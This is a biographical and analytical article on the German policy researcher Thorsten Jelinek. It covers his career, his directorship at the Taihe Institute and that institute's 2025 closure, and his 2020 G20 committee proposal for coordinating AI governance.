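# Thorsten Jelinek: career and work on AI governance

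## Education, industry posts and the World Economic Forum

Thorsten Jelinek is a German policy researcher who writes about how states and international bodies should govern artificial intelligence. He is known in the AI governance literature mainly for a 2020 proposal, written with Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi, for a permanent G20 committee to coordinate AI governance. He was Europe director of the Taihe Institute, a Beijing think tank that closed in September 2025, and by August 2026 he was a managing director of an investment firm in Berlin. His earlier career included business computing, social science, and time at several large European and Chinese companies and the World Economic Forum.

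Most of the biographical facts come from short profiles that his employers and hosts published, usually to introduce him as a fellow or speaker. Such profiles are good evidence that someone holds a degree or worked for a company, but much weaker evidence of what they accomplished there, because the profiles rarely give dates and their subjects often supply the text.

### AI governance, the G20 and the Think 20

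AI governance is the set of laws, standards, institutions and agreements by which governments, companies and international bodies steer the development and use of AI. Some of it is binding law. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, imposes heavier duties on an AI system the more harm its use could do. Some is voluntary, such as the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's member states adopted in the same year. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, a short book on technology and international relations, Jelinek (2023) wrote that regulators in Europe, China and increasingly the United States have approached AI through its risks, whereas governments did not regard the early Internet as a long-term threat.

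The G20 is a forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. Its leaders hold a yearly summit. It has no permanent secretariat, so the country holding that year's presidency sets the agenda and runs the meetings. Its declarations are not legally binding. The forum is relevant to AI because the United States, China and the European Union are all members. In a book published a few months before the African Union joined, Jelinek valued the loose diplomatic links that the G20 keeps open between rival blocs and supported giving the African Union a seat.

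The Think 20 (T20) is a network of think tanks that advises the G20. Researchers write policy briefs for it, which are short papers that end in recommendations. The network draws on these briefs for a yearly communiqué to the G20's leaders, who are free to ignore it. When one of Jelinek's profiles mentions that one of his briefs contributed to a T20 communiqué, the claim is that other think tanks took up the idea, which doesn't imply that any government did.

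### Three degrees under several names

Jelinek's first degree was a German diploma in business information systems from the Berlin university of applied sciences now called Berliner Hochschule für Technik. He then earned an MSc in organisational and social psychology at the London School of Economics, followed by a PhD at Cambridge.

Five organisations have published versions of this list, with slightly different wording. The fullest and latest is *Thorsten Jelinek*, from the Group on Earth Observations, an intergovernmental partnership for sharing environmental data. The Hertie School, a Berlin university of public policy where he is a research fellow, and the University of Cambridge have also published versions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, introduced him to an audience in 2022 with *Dr. Thorsten Jelinek*. His present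 employer, Wermuth Asset Management, includes a few lines on him in *Our People*.

| Profile | First degree | Subject of the doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Group on Earth Observations | Diploma, business information systems | Social and political sciences |
| Hertie School | Degree, business administration and software engineering | Sociology |
| University of Cambridge | BS, computer science and business administration | Social sciences |
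| ITU | BSc, software engineering and business administration | Sociology |
| Wermuth Asset Management | Diploma, software engineering | None given |

These look like different translations of the same two qualifications. The German *Diplom* had no exact English equivalent, and a diploma from a university of applied sciences is often listed as a bachelor's degree in an English CV. Cambridge's Department of Sociology was part of a Faculty of Social and Political Sciences for much of the 2000s, which would explain all three labels for the doctorate. All five give the same universities, though Cambridge uses an older name, Beuth, for the one in Berlin. None of the three degrees is in law or international relations, although much of his later writing is about relations between states.

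The profiles give no years for any of the degrees. In the bibliography of *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jelinek lists a 225-page work of his own from 2009, *A Critical Assessment of Competing Representations of Contemporary China*, with the Department of Sociology at Cambridge in place of a publisher. The subtitle refers to working at a big Chinese technology company. The work is very likely his doctoral thesis, though he does not call it one there.

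If so, his interest in China predates his work on AI governance by at least a decade. Judging from the title, he used working life inside a single company to compare rival accounts of what kind of country China was. The subject fits with his earlier study of the psychology of organisations in London. He kept his connection with Cambridge afterwards. The Hertie School and the ITU both describe him as an affiliated scholar of Cambridge's sociology department, and he gave the department as his address in the 2023 book. Peter Nolan, who signed the book's foreword from Cambridge, is a scholar of the Chinese economy, and Jelinek cites two of his books on China's economic transition.

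### Six companies, few dates

The Group on Earth Observations lists six employers from earlier in Jelinek's career: the German engineering group Siemens, the European aircraft maker Airbus/EADS, the American management consultancy McKinsey & Company, the German media group Bertelsmann, and the Chinese telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

The profile does not give a job title, date or place of work for any of these companies, or indicate their order. The Hertie School and the ITU omit the company names and write only that he held managerial positions in the information and communications technology industry. That description fits Siemens, Huawei and ZTE better than the other three, but it does not show what he managed or where. The public record does not show whether, for example, he spent a few months on a project at ZTE or five years in its management.

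Jelinek's post at EADS must fall between 2000, when the company was formed, and the start of 2014, when it took the Airbus name. The subtitle of the 2009 study suggests that he spent time inside a Chinese technology company. Huawei and ZTE are the only Chinese technology companies among his known employers, so one of them is the most likely setting for the study, which would put him there by 2009 at the latest. This is a guess, since Jelinek does not name the company in the subtitle.

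The length of his career is equally unclear. The Group on Earth Observations' *Thorsten Jelinek*, which lists publications from 2026, credits him with more than 25 years of experience in Europe, Asia and the United States. An earlier version from about 2024 gives the same figure. Wermuth Asset Management puts it at more than 20. These figures suggest that he started work around the end of the 1990s, in which case he had probably been working for some years before he finished his doctorate.

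### The telecoms industry he worked in

Telecommunications was changing fast in those years, and Jelinek later wrote its history in the first two chapters of *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He writes that for most of the twentieth century, each large Western country had one telephone operator with a legal monopoly. The operator bought its equipment from one or a few favoured suppliers, such as Siemens, and the equipment did not work with other countries' networks. Governments kept new entrants out. Smaller and poorer countries had to buy from the same few suppliers, which gave them little chance to learn to build the technology themselves.

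An antitrust suit by the United States government led to the break-up of AT&T in 1984. Britain and Japan ended their monopolies at about the same time, and a European directive required the rest of the European Union to follow by January 1998. Operators cut back their own research and left it to the specialist suppliers, which now sold to anyone. If Jelinek entered the industry around the end of the 1990s, he arrived just after this change, when much of the technical knowledge had moved to the kind of company he worked for.

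China entered the same market by another route. In Jelinek's account, the government set up a national research programme, imported Western technology and admitted foreign investment, then gradually opened a market for equipment makers. He concludes that market forces alone would not have let China catch up, and that it copied what Western states had done earlier. This interpretation gives the Chinese state a good deal of credit, but Huawei did grow into one of the largest suppliers in a very concentrated business. According to Nolan's foreword, the top five firms hold two thirds of the telecoms equipment market.

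### The World Economic Forum

At some point before he joined the Taihe Institute, Jelinek was an associate director at the World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos. Digital Watch's directory entry *World Economic Forum* describes it as a not-for-profit foundation, established in 1971 and based just outside Geneva, whose members are large corporations from around the world. It brings company heads, politicians and academics together to work on shared agendas. It has no power to make rules, so any influence it has comes from who attends and what they agree to do afterwards.

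All the profiles mention this post, but they give only his title, not the years, the programme he worked on or the size of his team. It would be wrong to assume that he worked on AI there.

His later writing uses some of the Forum's vocabulary. In 2022 he published an article with Michael Max Bühler and Konrad Nübel on preparing workers for the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase popularized by the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, and the 2023 book cites Schwab's essay on the subject. Jelinek also recommends in the book that a global committee on AI be linked to a digital trade framework from the World Trade Organization and the Forum. That framework covers areas such as the legal recognition of electronic documents and digital identities for people and objects. None of this proves much about his time in Geneva, since many people who never worked for the Forum also used Schwab's phrase.

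The Forum practises multistakeholderism, in which companies and other private bodies take part in decisions alongside governments. Jelinek describes the version that developed around the Internet as dominated by the private sector. To reform global governance, he instead favours multilateralism, meaning negotiation among states, which he calls the only possible way to counter concentrations of power.

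### How this background bears on his later work

None of the profiles explains how Jelinek got from these posts to AI governance, so any account of what they gave him is inference.

The technical training probably helped most with networks and standards. Someone with a diploma in business computing and a few years at equipment makers can follow arguments about 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, or who controls a technical standard. The training less obviously prepared him to judge AI models. He presumably took the diploma in the 1990s, well before the methods behind current systems, and his writing on AI is mainly about institutions.

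The influence of social science is clearer. *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* concludes that technology changes people's opportunities and the distribution of power among them, but does not determine the course of history. Jelinek applies this to the Internet, whose decentralised design did not by itself keep it open and free. In his account, political choices, commercial pressure and gaps in regulation shaped it as much as its engineering did. This argument is familiar in sociology, and it leads fairly directly to an interest in institutions, because if the effects of AI depend on choices, it matters who makes them and in which forum.

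Jelinek has worked for both Siemens and Huawei, as few people who write on AI governance have, and it seems likely that this made it easier for him to speak to both China and the West. The Group on Earth Observations records that he worked with a task force of the Federation of German Industries, travelled to China with German government delegations and spoke at the European Parliament about 5G and relations between China and the West. The epigraph of his book is a remark by Bertrand Russell, who went to China to teach and thought more and more about what he had to learn there.

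Jelinek worked for Huawei and ZTE earlier in his career, and he has argued in public about whether Western governments should allow Chinese equipment in their mobile networks, a question in which both companies have a direct commercial interest. He also worked for Siemens, which competed with the Chinese suppliers for years. This employment history is worth knowing when reading his work on Chinese technology, though it is not evidence that his arguments are wrong.

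## The Taihe Institute, its closure in 2025 and his posts since

After the World Economic Forum, Jelinek joined the Taihe Institute, which had opened in Beijing in 2013. He was its Europe director for at least five years. Most of his known work with international organisations dates from this period, including the 2020 proposal for a G20 committee on AI.

### What the institute did

The World Economic Forum's undated directory entry, *Taihe Institute*, gives the institute's mission as "to identify, advise and solve global issues". It mentions 100 research experts, and research centres in the United States and Germany. The research fields it lists range from economics, law and education to military affairs, information security and public diplomacy, so it is hard to tell where the institute was strong. The entry leaves out who owned and funded the institute.

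The institute held a conference, the Taihe Civilizations Forum, and published a monthly English-language magazine, *TI Observer*, with contributions from diplomats, policy makers and business people. James Traub, writing in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* in July 2022, cited *TI Observer*'s issue on non-alignment. The institute also started a book series in 2019 with lectures on Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* by Xue Guo'an, a general and one of its senior fellows. CITIC Press, a state-owned company, published that volume.

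Together with the Intelligence & Alliance Think Tank, the Taihe Institute published a report in August 2021 that blamed the United States for the worldwide spread of COVID-19. The earliest known outbreak was in Wuhan, China, and Chinese officials were then trying to shift attention to the United States. The report supported their position. Nothing in the public record connects Jelinek with the report.

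### The Europe directorship

None of the profiles gives the date Jelinek joined. The earliest dated use of his title is from October 2018, when an American non-profit reprinted one of his essays on a web page, *The Humpty Dumpty Institute Collaborates with the Taihe Institute*, and introduced him as "the Director of Taihe Institute Europe". He may have started earlier. The Group on Earth Observations lists him as a speaker at a forum in Beijing in 2017, but does not say in what capacity he attended.

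Sources give his title slightly differently. *Europe Pressed Between China-US Trade Spat* (Li and Bai, 2019) calls him the European Director. The University of Cambridge and the ITU list him as "Europe director" and senior fellow, while the Hertie School mentions only the fellowship. None of them mentions a "Europe Center", so that was probably not the official name of his office. The research centre in Germany may have been the same office, since Jelinek lived in Berlin, but this is a guess. It is also unclear whether he had any staff.

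The early essay that the non-profit reprinted first appeared in the *Culture Report*, a yearbook from Europe's national cultural institutes and a German foreign relations institute. The essay covers relations between China and the West after a long rapprochement. Jelinek observed that China had opened up over several decades but still upset Western expectations, and he mentioned the accusations that it violates human rights at home and ignores laws abroad.

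The other text is the interview by Li and Bai, reporters for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Washington was pressing European governments to keep Huawei, one of Jelinek's former employers, out of their 5G networks, and the French president had just declined to go along. Li and Bai asked whether that was the mainstream European view. Jelinek began his answer by comparing talk about "Europe" with measuring an average body temperature, presumably because the average hides large differences between countries. A good part of his job seems to have been explaining China to Europeans, as he did in the essay, and Europe to the Chinese, as he did in this interview.

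### UN, OECD, ITU and Belt and Road forums

Jelinek's hosts and employers list five sets of international meetings or bodies in which he took part during these years. (The G20's think tank network is a sixth.)

| Forum | What it is | Jelinek's part |
|---|---|---|
| Belt and Road Forum for International Cooperation, 2017, 2019 and 2023 | Beijing summit on China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad | Gave presentations and moderated roundtables |
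| UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation | Panel that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2018 | "Contributed" |
| Multistakeholder Advisory Group of the Internet Governance Forum | Group that helps plan the UN's yearly meeting on Internet policy | "Contributed" |
| Trust in Business | Initiative of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies | Member, or member of its advisory board |
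| Connect2Recover | ITU programme from the pandemic years to strengthen digital infrastructure | Member; took part in an event in November 2022 |

The word "contributed" could mean a large role or a very small one. Jelinek was not among the UN panel's roughly twenty members. The panel also took submissions and held consultations around the world, so his contribution may have been a paper or a comment at a meeting. Neither the Hertie School nor the ITU calls him a member of the Internet Governance Forum's advisory group. Both call him a member of the OECD initiative, but only the ITU says he is on its advisory board.

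Jelinek's part in the Belt and Road Forums is better documented. The Group on Earth Observations gives the years, the kind of work he did and his subjects, which were sustainable infrastructure and digital governance. He belonged to the summit's forum for exchange between think tanks and took part repeatedly over six years.

Think tank exchanges have a political purpose in this setting. In *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises*, a study of Chinese think tanks from the German research institute MERICS, Grünberg and Stec (2024) write that China's leader, Xi Jinping, announced an international council for Belt and Road think tanks at the 2019 forum, listing it alongside media liaison and other communications work. Rolland (2020) goes further in *Commanding Ideas* and treats Belt and Road think tank networks as a means for Beijing to build influence abroad. A foreign speaker at these meetings could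 disagree with his hosts, and the public profiles of Jelinek don't cover what he said there.

### The closure in September 2025

The institute ceased to exist on 12 September 2025. Six days later *Lianhe Zaobao*, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore, reported that the closure was closely linked to the downfall of Gao Yichen, a former vice minister of state security. The headline used the word *qudi*, which refers to a ban or suppression by the authorities. If that is right, the authorities shut the institute down, and it did not simply run out of money or choose to close.

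Gao had spent much of his career in China's security apparatus. In 2005 he became deputy director of the office that runs the campaign against the Falun Gong religious movement, according to ChinaAid's *Gao Yichen, former deputy director of the 610 Office, is under investigation* (2025). The Communist Party's disciplinary commission announced on 9 June 2025 that it was investigating Gao, who was 75 and had retired.

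The Party expelled him the following January. In *Former security official expelled from Party for serious violations* (2026), Cui reported for the state-run *China Daily* that investigators had found that Gao colluded with business, took large sums of money, interfered in court cases and kept using his influence after he retired. The case then went to prosecutors.

Cui does not mention the Taihe Institute, so the claim that Gao was linked to it depends on *Lianhe Zaobao*. The institute closed three months after the investigation became public, which is weak evidence for the link, and the nature of the link is unclear. Nothing in the public record connects Jelinek with Gao, the investigation or the reasons for the closure.

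The closure came shortly before a wider reorganisation of Chinese think tanks. In January 2026 the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank with close links to senior policy makers, moved from the state planning commission to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Caixin Global's *China Moves Powerful Think Tank Under State Academy Amid Reform Push* (2026) reports that officials described the transfer as part of a reform of the whole think tank system. The transfer explains little about Taihe's closure, because the China Center survived and only changed supervisors.

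Political dissent is an even less likely reason. Neagli (2020), in *Conditional Autonomy in Chinese Think Tanks*, argues that the Party gives think tanks some autonomy as long as they do not threaten its legitimacy by criticising it openly or promoting ideas it considers dangerous. One of his two cases is the Unirule Institute of Economics, which five economists founded in 1993 to argue for market reforms. Grünberg and Stec recount that it had to shut down in 2019. Taihe, by contrast, had published a report that blamed the United States for the pandemic, which a dissident institute would be unlikely to do. If *Lianhe Zaobao* is right, Taihe closed because of its connections, and its publications had little to do with the closure.

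### Access and independence

The main attraction of such a post for a policy adviser is access. Open discussion with Chinese officials has become rarer, and think tanks are one of the remaining channels. Grünberg and Stec count more than 1,900 of them in China. Before the pandemic, a delegation of Chinese think tank researchers visited Brussels about every two months, and visits have since resumed. They are critical of the system, but think these contacts help keep conversations going when governments are in conflict. Such contacts matter for someone who proposes international institutions for AI, because a body that includes both the United States and China needs the consent of both, and an adviser who never talks to anyone in Beijing has little idea what the Chinese government would accept.

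Taihe was most likely a civil think tank, since the Forum's entry on it names no ministry or university above it. In the classification that Grünberg and Stec use, civil think tanks have no parent body, have to raise their own money and have the least direct effect on policy. Official think tanks are units of the government or the Party and have the most influence on policy but the least freedom. Semi-official think tanks belong to universities or other public bodies. If Taihe was a civil think tank, the post would have introduced Jelinek to scholars, retired officials and conference organisers more often than to the people who decide China's AI policy. However, his three invitations to the Belt and Road Forum suggest that the post could get him into meetings the government cared about.

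Doubts about independence start with how China supervises these bodies. Since 2017 a civil think tank, which registers with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, has also needed a second overseer, either a government department or the Federation of Social Science. The second overseer reviews the think tank's political work, staff, seminars and exchanges with foreigners, and a think tank that loses this overseer can lose its legal registration. Grünberg and Stec conclude that room for truly independent think tanks has become negligible. They give the example of the Center for China and Globalization, which calls itself independent and is very active in Brussels, but may have links to the Party department that cultivates influential people outside the Party.

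As a director living in Berlin, Jelinek had more freedom than a researcher in Beijing. He could publish where he liked and travel without permission. But the Taihe Institute was under the same supervision as any other Chinese think tank, and it could presumably have replaced him if his views had become awkward.

Rolland makes a harsher case, arguing that authoritarian governments regard think tanks as propaganda tools for shaping opinion abroad. She says this works because audiences are less guarded with an apparently independent expert than with an official, even if the message is the same, and that parliamentary staff and civil servants then repeat the talking points in their own memos. By that logic, a European director would be especially useful to a Chinese institute because he would seem even more independent.

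This is a plausible account of what Beijing wants from its think tanks, but a less convincing one of everyone who works with them. Rolland wrote for the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, and her evidence is mainly about organisations. She cites a Chinese-backed institute in Budapest that issued more than 600 briefing papers in 2019, most of them uncritical of China's projects. That is good evidence about the institute, but it isn't enough to establish whether a particular adviser changed his views to please an employer.

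Grünberg and Stec warn against treating all Chinese think tank researchers as mouthpieces. Feng Yujun of Fudan University, for example, has consistently criticised Russia's invasion of Ukraine and called on China to keep its distance from Moscow. But even dissent is hard to interpret. A critical article may show courage, or the authorities may tolerate it because it is useful, or they may have arranged it to make the author more credible abroad. Grünberg and Stec think the authorities are more likely to have arranged an article if it is in a foreign language or appears outside China. Nearly all of Jelinek's work would fall under that suspicion, though the test was designed for Chinese scholars and is poorly suited to a German who writes in English.

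Jelinek's agreement with Beijing is also hard to interpret. He favours negotiation among states over arrangements in which companies share the decisions, and multilateralism and global governance are among the themes on which China expects its think tanks to change foreign opinion. But many European governments and nearly everyone at the United Nations also favour multilateralism, so he could easily have reached this view without Taihe's influence.

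Whatever he wrote, the post probably hurt Jelinek's credibility with readers who distrust such institutes and discount even the good work of their staff. In *Crisis and resilience*, Xie, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied 69,154 articles from 2020 to 2024 and describe Chinese think tanks as facing growing pressure from abroad and constraints in international debate. Jelinek did not hide the affiliation, which appears in most of his profiles from those years. Rolland recommends that think tanks in democracies publish who their sponsors are and how much each gives, but no such figures are public for Taihe's work in Europe.

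His statements about what China intends are worth checking against writers with no post at a Chinese institution. The design of an international committee is easier to judge because a reader can examine its membership and powers without relying on his word.

### His posts in 2026

Jelinek now works mainly in investment. He is one of two managing directors listed by Wermuth Asset Management, which invests in what it calls the green industrial revolution. He works on sustainable technologies and AI there. The other managing director is the company's founder, Jochen Wermuth, a former Deutsche Bank director who has overseen about a billion dollars of investments.

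He is also a research fellow at the Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance and a visiting professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Aerospace Information Research Institute. The Group on Earth Observations already listed both posts in about 2024, when he was still at Taihe. He co-founded GemeinWerk, a company that helped set up a digital cooperative through which German construction firms can share data. The older profile lists him as GemeinWerk's chief executive, but the newer one lists him only as a co-founder.

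Through the professorship, Jelinek still has a formal tie to a Chinese institution, one closer to the state than Taihe appears to have been. Grünberg and Stec class the Academy as a semi-official think tank under the State Council, China's cabinet. An institute that works with satellite data has less reason to take positions on foreign policy, but the two subjects overlap. In 2024 he listed a forthcoming article on using such data for a greener Belt and Road.

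Neither the newer profile from the Group on Earth Observations, which includes papers from 2026, nor his entry at Wermuth mentions the Taihe Institute. Six items no longer appear in the profile's list of selected publications. Three concern China: the satellite data article, a 2023 paper on the future of the Belt and Road, and the 2018 essay on China and the West. The other three are about data sharing in construction, infrastructure technology and the training of workers. The four new items are mostly recent work on AI.

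The omission may mean little, since short profiles often drop a former employer, particularly one that no longer exists, and the newer version still includes the Belt and Road Forums, the Chinese professorship, Huawei and ZTE. However, it also keeps his old post at the World Economic Forum, and a reader who sees only this version will miss the job he held when he did much of his work on AI governance.

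The date he left Taihe is not public. He was still its Europe director in about 2024, and the post had ended by 12 September 2025 because the institute had closed. It is also unknown whether he had already moved to Wermuth by then.

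## The proposal for a G20 committee on AI, with Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi

Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach first proposed a G20 committee in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for the Think 20 in 2020, when Saudi Arabia held the G20 presidency. They wanted the committee, or CCGAI, to help coordinate the many bodies that were starting to work on AI.

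Part of the argument comes from "The Future Rulers?", an essay on AI ethics and governance that Jelinek wrote alone and published the same year. It appeared in *Reset Europe*, a collection from a German institute for foreign cultural relations. Like the essay, the brief divides the risks of AI into direct threats, which people experience in a particular domain, and structural imbalances, which build up over a longer time.

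The direct threats are mainly cyberattacks. The brief predicts that AI will expand existing attacks, make them more precise and allow new ones, some with physical effects. Accidents also count as direct threats, since attackers can learn to exploit them. The structural imbalances include mass unemployment and the loss of skills, especially in poorer countries, as well as less privacy and a shift of power away from citizens. Authoritarian states could become totalitarian, and democratic institutions could erode.

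This division is useful because a government can set up an early warning system for attacks on its power grid, but such a system won't help much with a slow loss of skilled jobs. The division is less clear for lethal autonomous weapons. The brief classes them as a structural imbalance because their spread could prolong unequal conflicts, but they are also a very direct threat to their targets. The brief also contains little about people losing control of highly capable AI systems, apart from unintended failures and a passing reference to "still distant scenarios of a transhumanist era".

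### The co-authors

Wendell Wallach was an ethicist at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. In 2019 he and Gary Marchant, a law professor, published an article calling for agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics. The brief cites this article when proposing the committee, so the basic idea of a coordinating body probably came more from Wallach than from Jelinek.

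Wallach explained the need for agility in a May 2020 webinar, Carnegie Council's *Agile Global Governance*. New technologies spread faster than governments can respond, and he connected this with the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge's 1980 book. A technology is easiest to steer early, when nobody knows much about its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, society depends on it and it is hard to change. Wallach wanted to try many ideas early and build on those that worked.

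Wallach was also the lead organiser of an International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which was due to meet in Prague in April 2020 but was prevented by the pandemic. When he began planning it, few international bodies were working on AI. By 2020 the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 were all doing so, and the problem was increasingly how to make them work together. At the Congress's first online session in March 2021, recorded in Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation*, Wallach put the lack of a way to do this first on his list of neglected concerns. The Congress was promoting a different remedy, a global governance network that grew out of a workshop at Stanford, so he evidently did not regard a G20 committee as the only option.

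Danil Kerimi listed the World Economic Forum, Jelinek's former employer, as his affiliation. According to the World Economic Forum's *Danil Kerimi*, he earned a law degree at Shandong University in China and worked on terrorism prevention at the UN before joining the Forum in 2008. At the Forum, he developed its strategy for working with governments on cyberspace. By July 2026 he was vice-chair of the committee that oversees the UN's intellectual property agency, according to Fudan University's *Danil Kerimi* (2026).

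There is no public record of how the three met. Jelinek and Kerimi may have overlapped at the Forum. Wallach said in the webinar that he had gone to China about every two months before the pandemic, so he could have met Jelinek through the Taihe Institute, but this is a guess.

### Why they wanted a coordinator

By 2020 governments, companies and researchers had written a large number of ethical principles for AI. Jelinek and colleagues thought that principles had been the easy part, and that three dynamics made it much harder to put them into practice:

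- AI consists of many technologies, whose risks vary by use, industry and country. Traditional regulation cannot match this complexity or keep up with the pace of change.
- Countries and companies are competing for leadership in AI. Competition encourages innovation, but it also weakens responsibility and concentrates resources in a few hands.
- Cultural and political differences produce conflicting rules, and nationalism and distrust of international bodies make the conflicts harder to settle.

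The institutions that dealt with the digital world already formed what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions and rules on one subject with no single authority above them. *Mapping global AI governance* (Schmitt, 2021) covers twelve of the most important international actors and initiatives on AI, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and two standards organisations. Almost none of their work involved binding law.

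The brief proposes metagovernance, the governance of governance. A metagovernor leaves most rule-making to existing bodies and tries to coordinate their work. It would find out who is doing what, point out gaps and contradictions, and pass each problem to the body best placed to handle it.

The three chose the G20 for its influence on international policy. Its members account for 85% of the world's economic output and about two thirds of the world's population, according to CAIDP's *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*. The G20 had also already endorsed a set of AI principles, drawn from those of the OECD, in June 2019. Schmitt considers this endorsement a major achievement for the OECD because it extended the principles to China and Russia, which are not OECD members.

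### How the committee would work

The CCGAI would be a permanent committee with its own charter and two or more co-chairs who rotate every year. It would convene heads of state and government together with important non-state representatives. It would have an advisory group, a working group, a unit to develop policies and an observatory to track AI developments below it. The committee would seek consensus, make recommendations and agree on plans, but it would have no direct power to enforce them. Jelinek and colleagues considered a single legal structure with such power neither feasible nor desirable.

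They proposed four institutional features for the committee. *Comprehensive coordination* means formal links within the G20, including with its business and civil society groups, and with outside organisations that work on AI. The committee would share out responsibilities and could help prepare treaties. *Accountable procedures* would make its decisions transparent and open to challenge. Since members will often disagree, the procedures would also have to allow for conflict and keep the discussion going.

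*Strategic foresight* covers monitoring, early warnings and a regularly updated list of threats. The committee would compare existing rules to find agreements, conflicts and gaps. It would also assess its own performance against six criteria, including coherence and effectiveness. *Public consultation* would give civil society groups and countries outside the G20 a formal way to take part in official policy discussions, through a separate secretariat. This is important for legitimacy because most countries are not G20 members but would be affected by the results.

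The initial agenda had seven themes:

1. Digital sovereignty, and how to balance it with international cooperation.
2. An inclusive digital economy, including a fair transition for workers.
3. Imbalances of market power, especially the needs of developing countries.
4. International security and the spread of offensive cyber technologies.
5. Unintended system failures and engineering loopholes.
6. AI for the common good, for example in health, energy and climate policy.
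7. The coordination machinery itself, since a failure of governance is also a risk.

Security was an ambitious choice because the G20 does not generally deal with it. The three included it because they believed disputes over AI security could split the existing institutions further.

The proposal gives no budget or staff numbers and does not explain what happens if members cannot reach consensus. It is also unclear about some of the committee's powers. In its strategic foresight role, the committee would not issue new governance instruments, but in its coordination role it could prepare and negotiate treaties. These provisions are compatible if the member states adopt the treaties themselves, but the brief does not state this.

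Jelinek and colleagues expected governments to hesitate over the commitment, so they also suggested a lighter Coordinating Forum for the Governance of AI, which would not require reforming the G20. Governments and other major stakeholders would attend voluntarily but regularly, discuss the goals and design of the future committee, and follow up with joint declarations and tasks. If this worked, the forum would develop into the committee.

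### An invented example

Suppose two G20 members, Country A and Country B, both regulate AI systems that read medical scans. A requires developers to let its inspectors examine the patient data used in training. B prohibits its patients' data from leaving the country. A company in B therefore cannot sell its system in A without breaking the law in one of the two countries.

The committee's observatory would notice the conflict while comparing national rules and report it. The working group would bring in the two health ministries and an existing body with relevant expertise, such as the World Health Organization. Patient groups could comment through the public consultation, and so could a small country outside the G20 that imports scanners from both. The working group might then suggest that inspectors approved by A examine the data inside B. The committee would recommend this solution, and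 each country would decide whether to change its rules.

This could work well if A and B had merely overlooked each other when they wrote their laws. It would probably fail if B had written its law to protect its companies from competition, or if A did not trust any inspection on B's territory. The committee could then only record the disagreement and return to it later.

### One coordinator or many bodies

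Around the same time, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in a 2020 paper whether AI governance should be centralised. They compared the history of other international regimes and found that a central institution can have more political weight and avoid duplicated work, but it can also be slow and brittle, and strict rules may put countries off joining. They warned that getting stuck with a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation, which might resolve on its own.

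Jelinek and colleagues cite this paper repeatedly and accept much of it, including that separate bodies are good at spotting problems and finding solutions that suit local conditions. But they argue that this works only if the bodies cooperate, and that growing nationalism was pushing them apart. Their proposal is also much less centralised than a world AI agency, because the existing bodies would keep their powers.

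Even without powers, the CCGAI would have some influence, because whoever runs it would help decide which conflicts reach the leaders. Charlotte Stix, in *Foundations for the future*, describes this kind of coordinating body as a fairly neutral place for discussion that can also act as a back office for its members. She adds that it should not pursue its own political agenda, but is not completely powerless.

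Later events partly support both sides. In 2021 Schmitt saw the first signs that the system was consolidating around the OECD without a central coordinator. But he looked mostly at voluntary principles, which are easier to agree on than binding rules. Four years later Alden, a professor of international relations at the London School of Economics, still described AI governance as divided between competing blocs. Spontaneous coordination seems to have done more to produce a common vocabulary than agreement between rival governments.

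### Rivals or like-minded countries

Another option is to exclude the rivals. In June 2020 fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of a Canadian and French initiative. The United States had resisted the idea, fearing it would lead to regulation. According to Schmitt, it dropped its opposition in 2019 because it came to see the partnership as a way to limit China's influence. Countries with similar political systems can agree faster and in more detail. Alden considers the 2023 code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process a more concrete step than many wider initiatives.

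He also notes the common criticism that such clubs exclude most of the world, deepen divisions between blocs and prompt outsiders to found parallel organisations. Jelinek and colleagues presented their committee as a complement to the Global Partnership. They expected support from middle powers, which have the most to lose if the large powers divide the world between them.

A committee that includes China and the United States also has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. The brief asks members to respect differences, in the hope that common views will emerge from debate. Wallach took a similar approach to China. In the 2020 webinar he said that Chinese lists of AI values emphasise harmony over rights, and that the West should discuss where human rights must be the framework and where their application might vary. He acknowledged the repression of the Uyghurs and said he was not trying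 to be an apologist. But the brief does not say where respect for differences should end, and such respect is a poor basis for a common policy if a member uses AI to repress a minority.

On the whole, the case for including rivals is convincing for problems that hurt everyone, such as accidents or attacks by criminals. Like-minded countries will probably get further on privacy and political freedom by working with each other. The two approaches are compatible, though governments have limited time and diplomats for both.

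### Can the G20 support a permanent body?

In their brief, Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi acknowledged that the G20's informality has helped it survive, because leaders can talk without committing themselves, and that its members resist reform. They also expected opposition from the Business 20, the G20's business group, because large companies would want to keep their privileged informal access. They therefore proposed making the G20 more formal only for AI.

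The G20, though informal, has created a lasting institution before. In response to the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and has a permanent secretariat in Basel. The board's recommendations are not legally binding either. But the leaders acted in the middle of a severe crisis, and central banks already had decades of practice in working together. In 2020, there was no comparable crisis in AI and no comparable history of cooperation on it.

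### What happened to the proposal

This may well be the brief that, according to one of Jelinek's profiles, contributed to a T20 communiqué. The same T20 task force also published *Managing the Transition to a Multi-Stakeholder Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Abdala, Ortega and Pomares, 2020), which likewise built on the G20's 2019 commitments.

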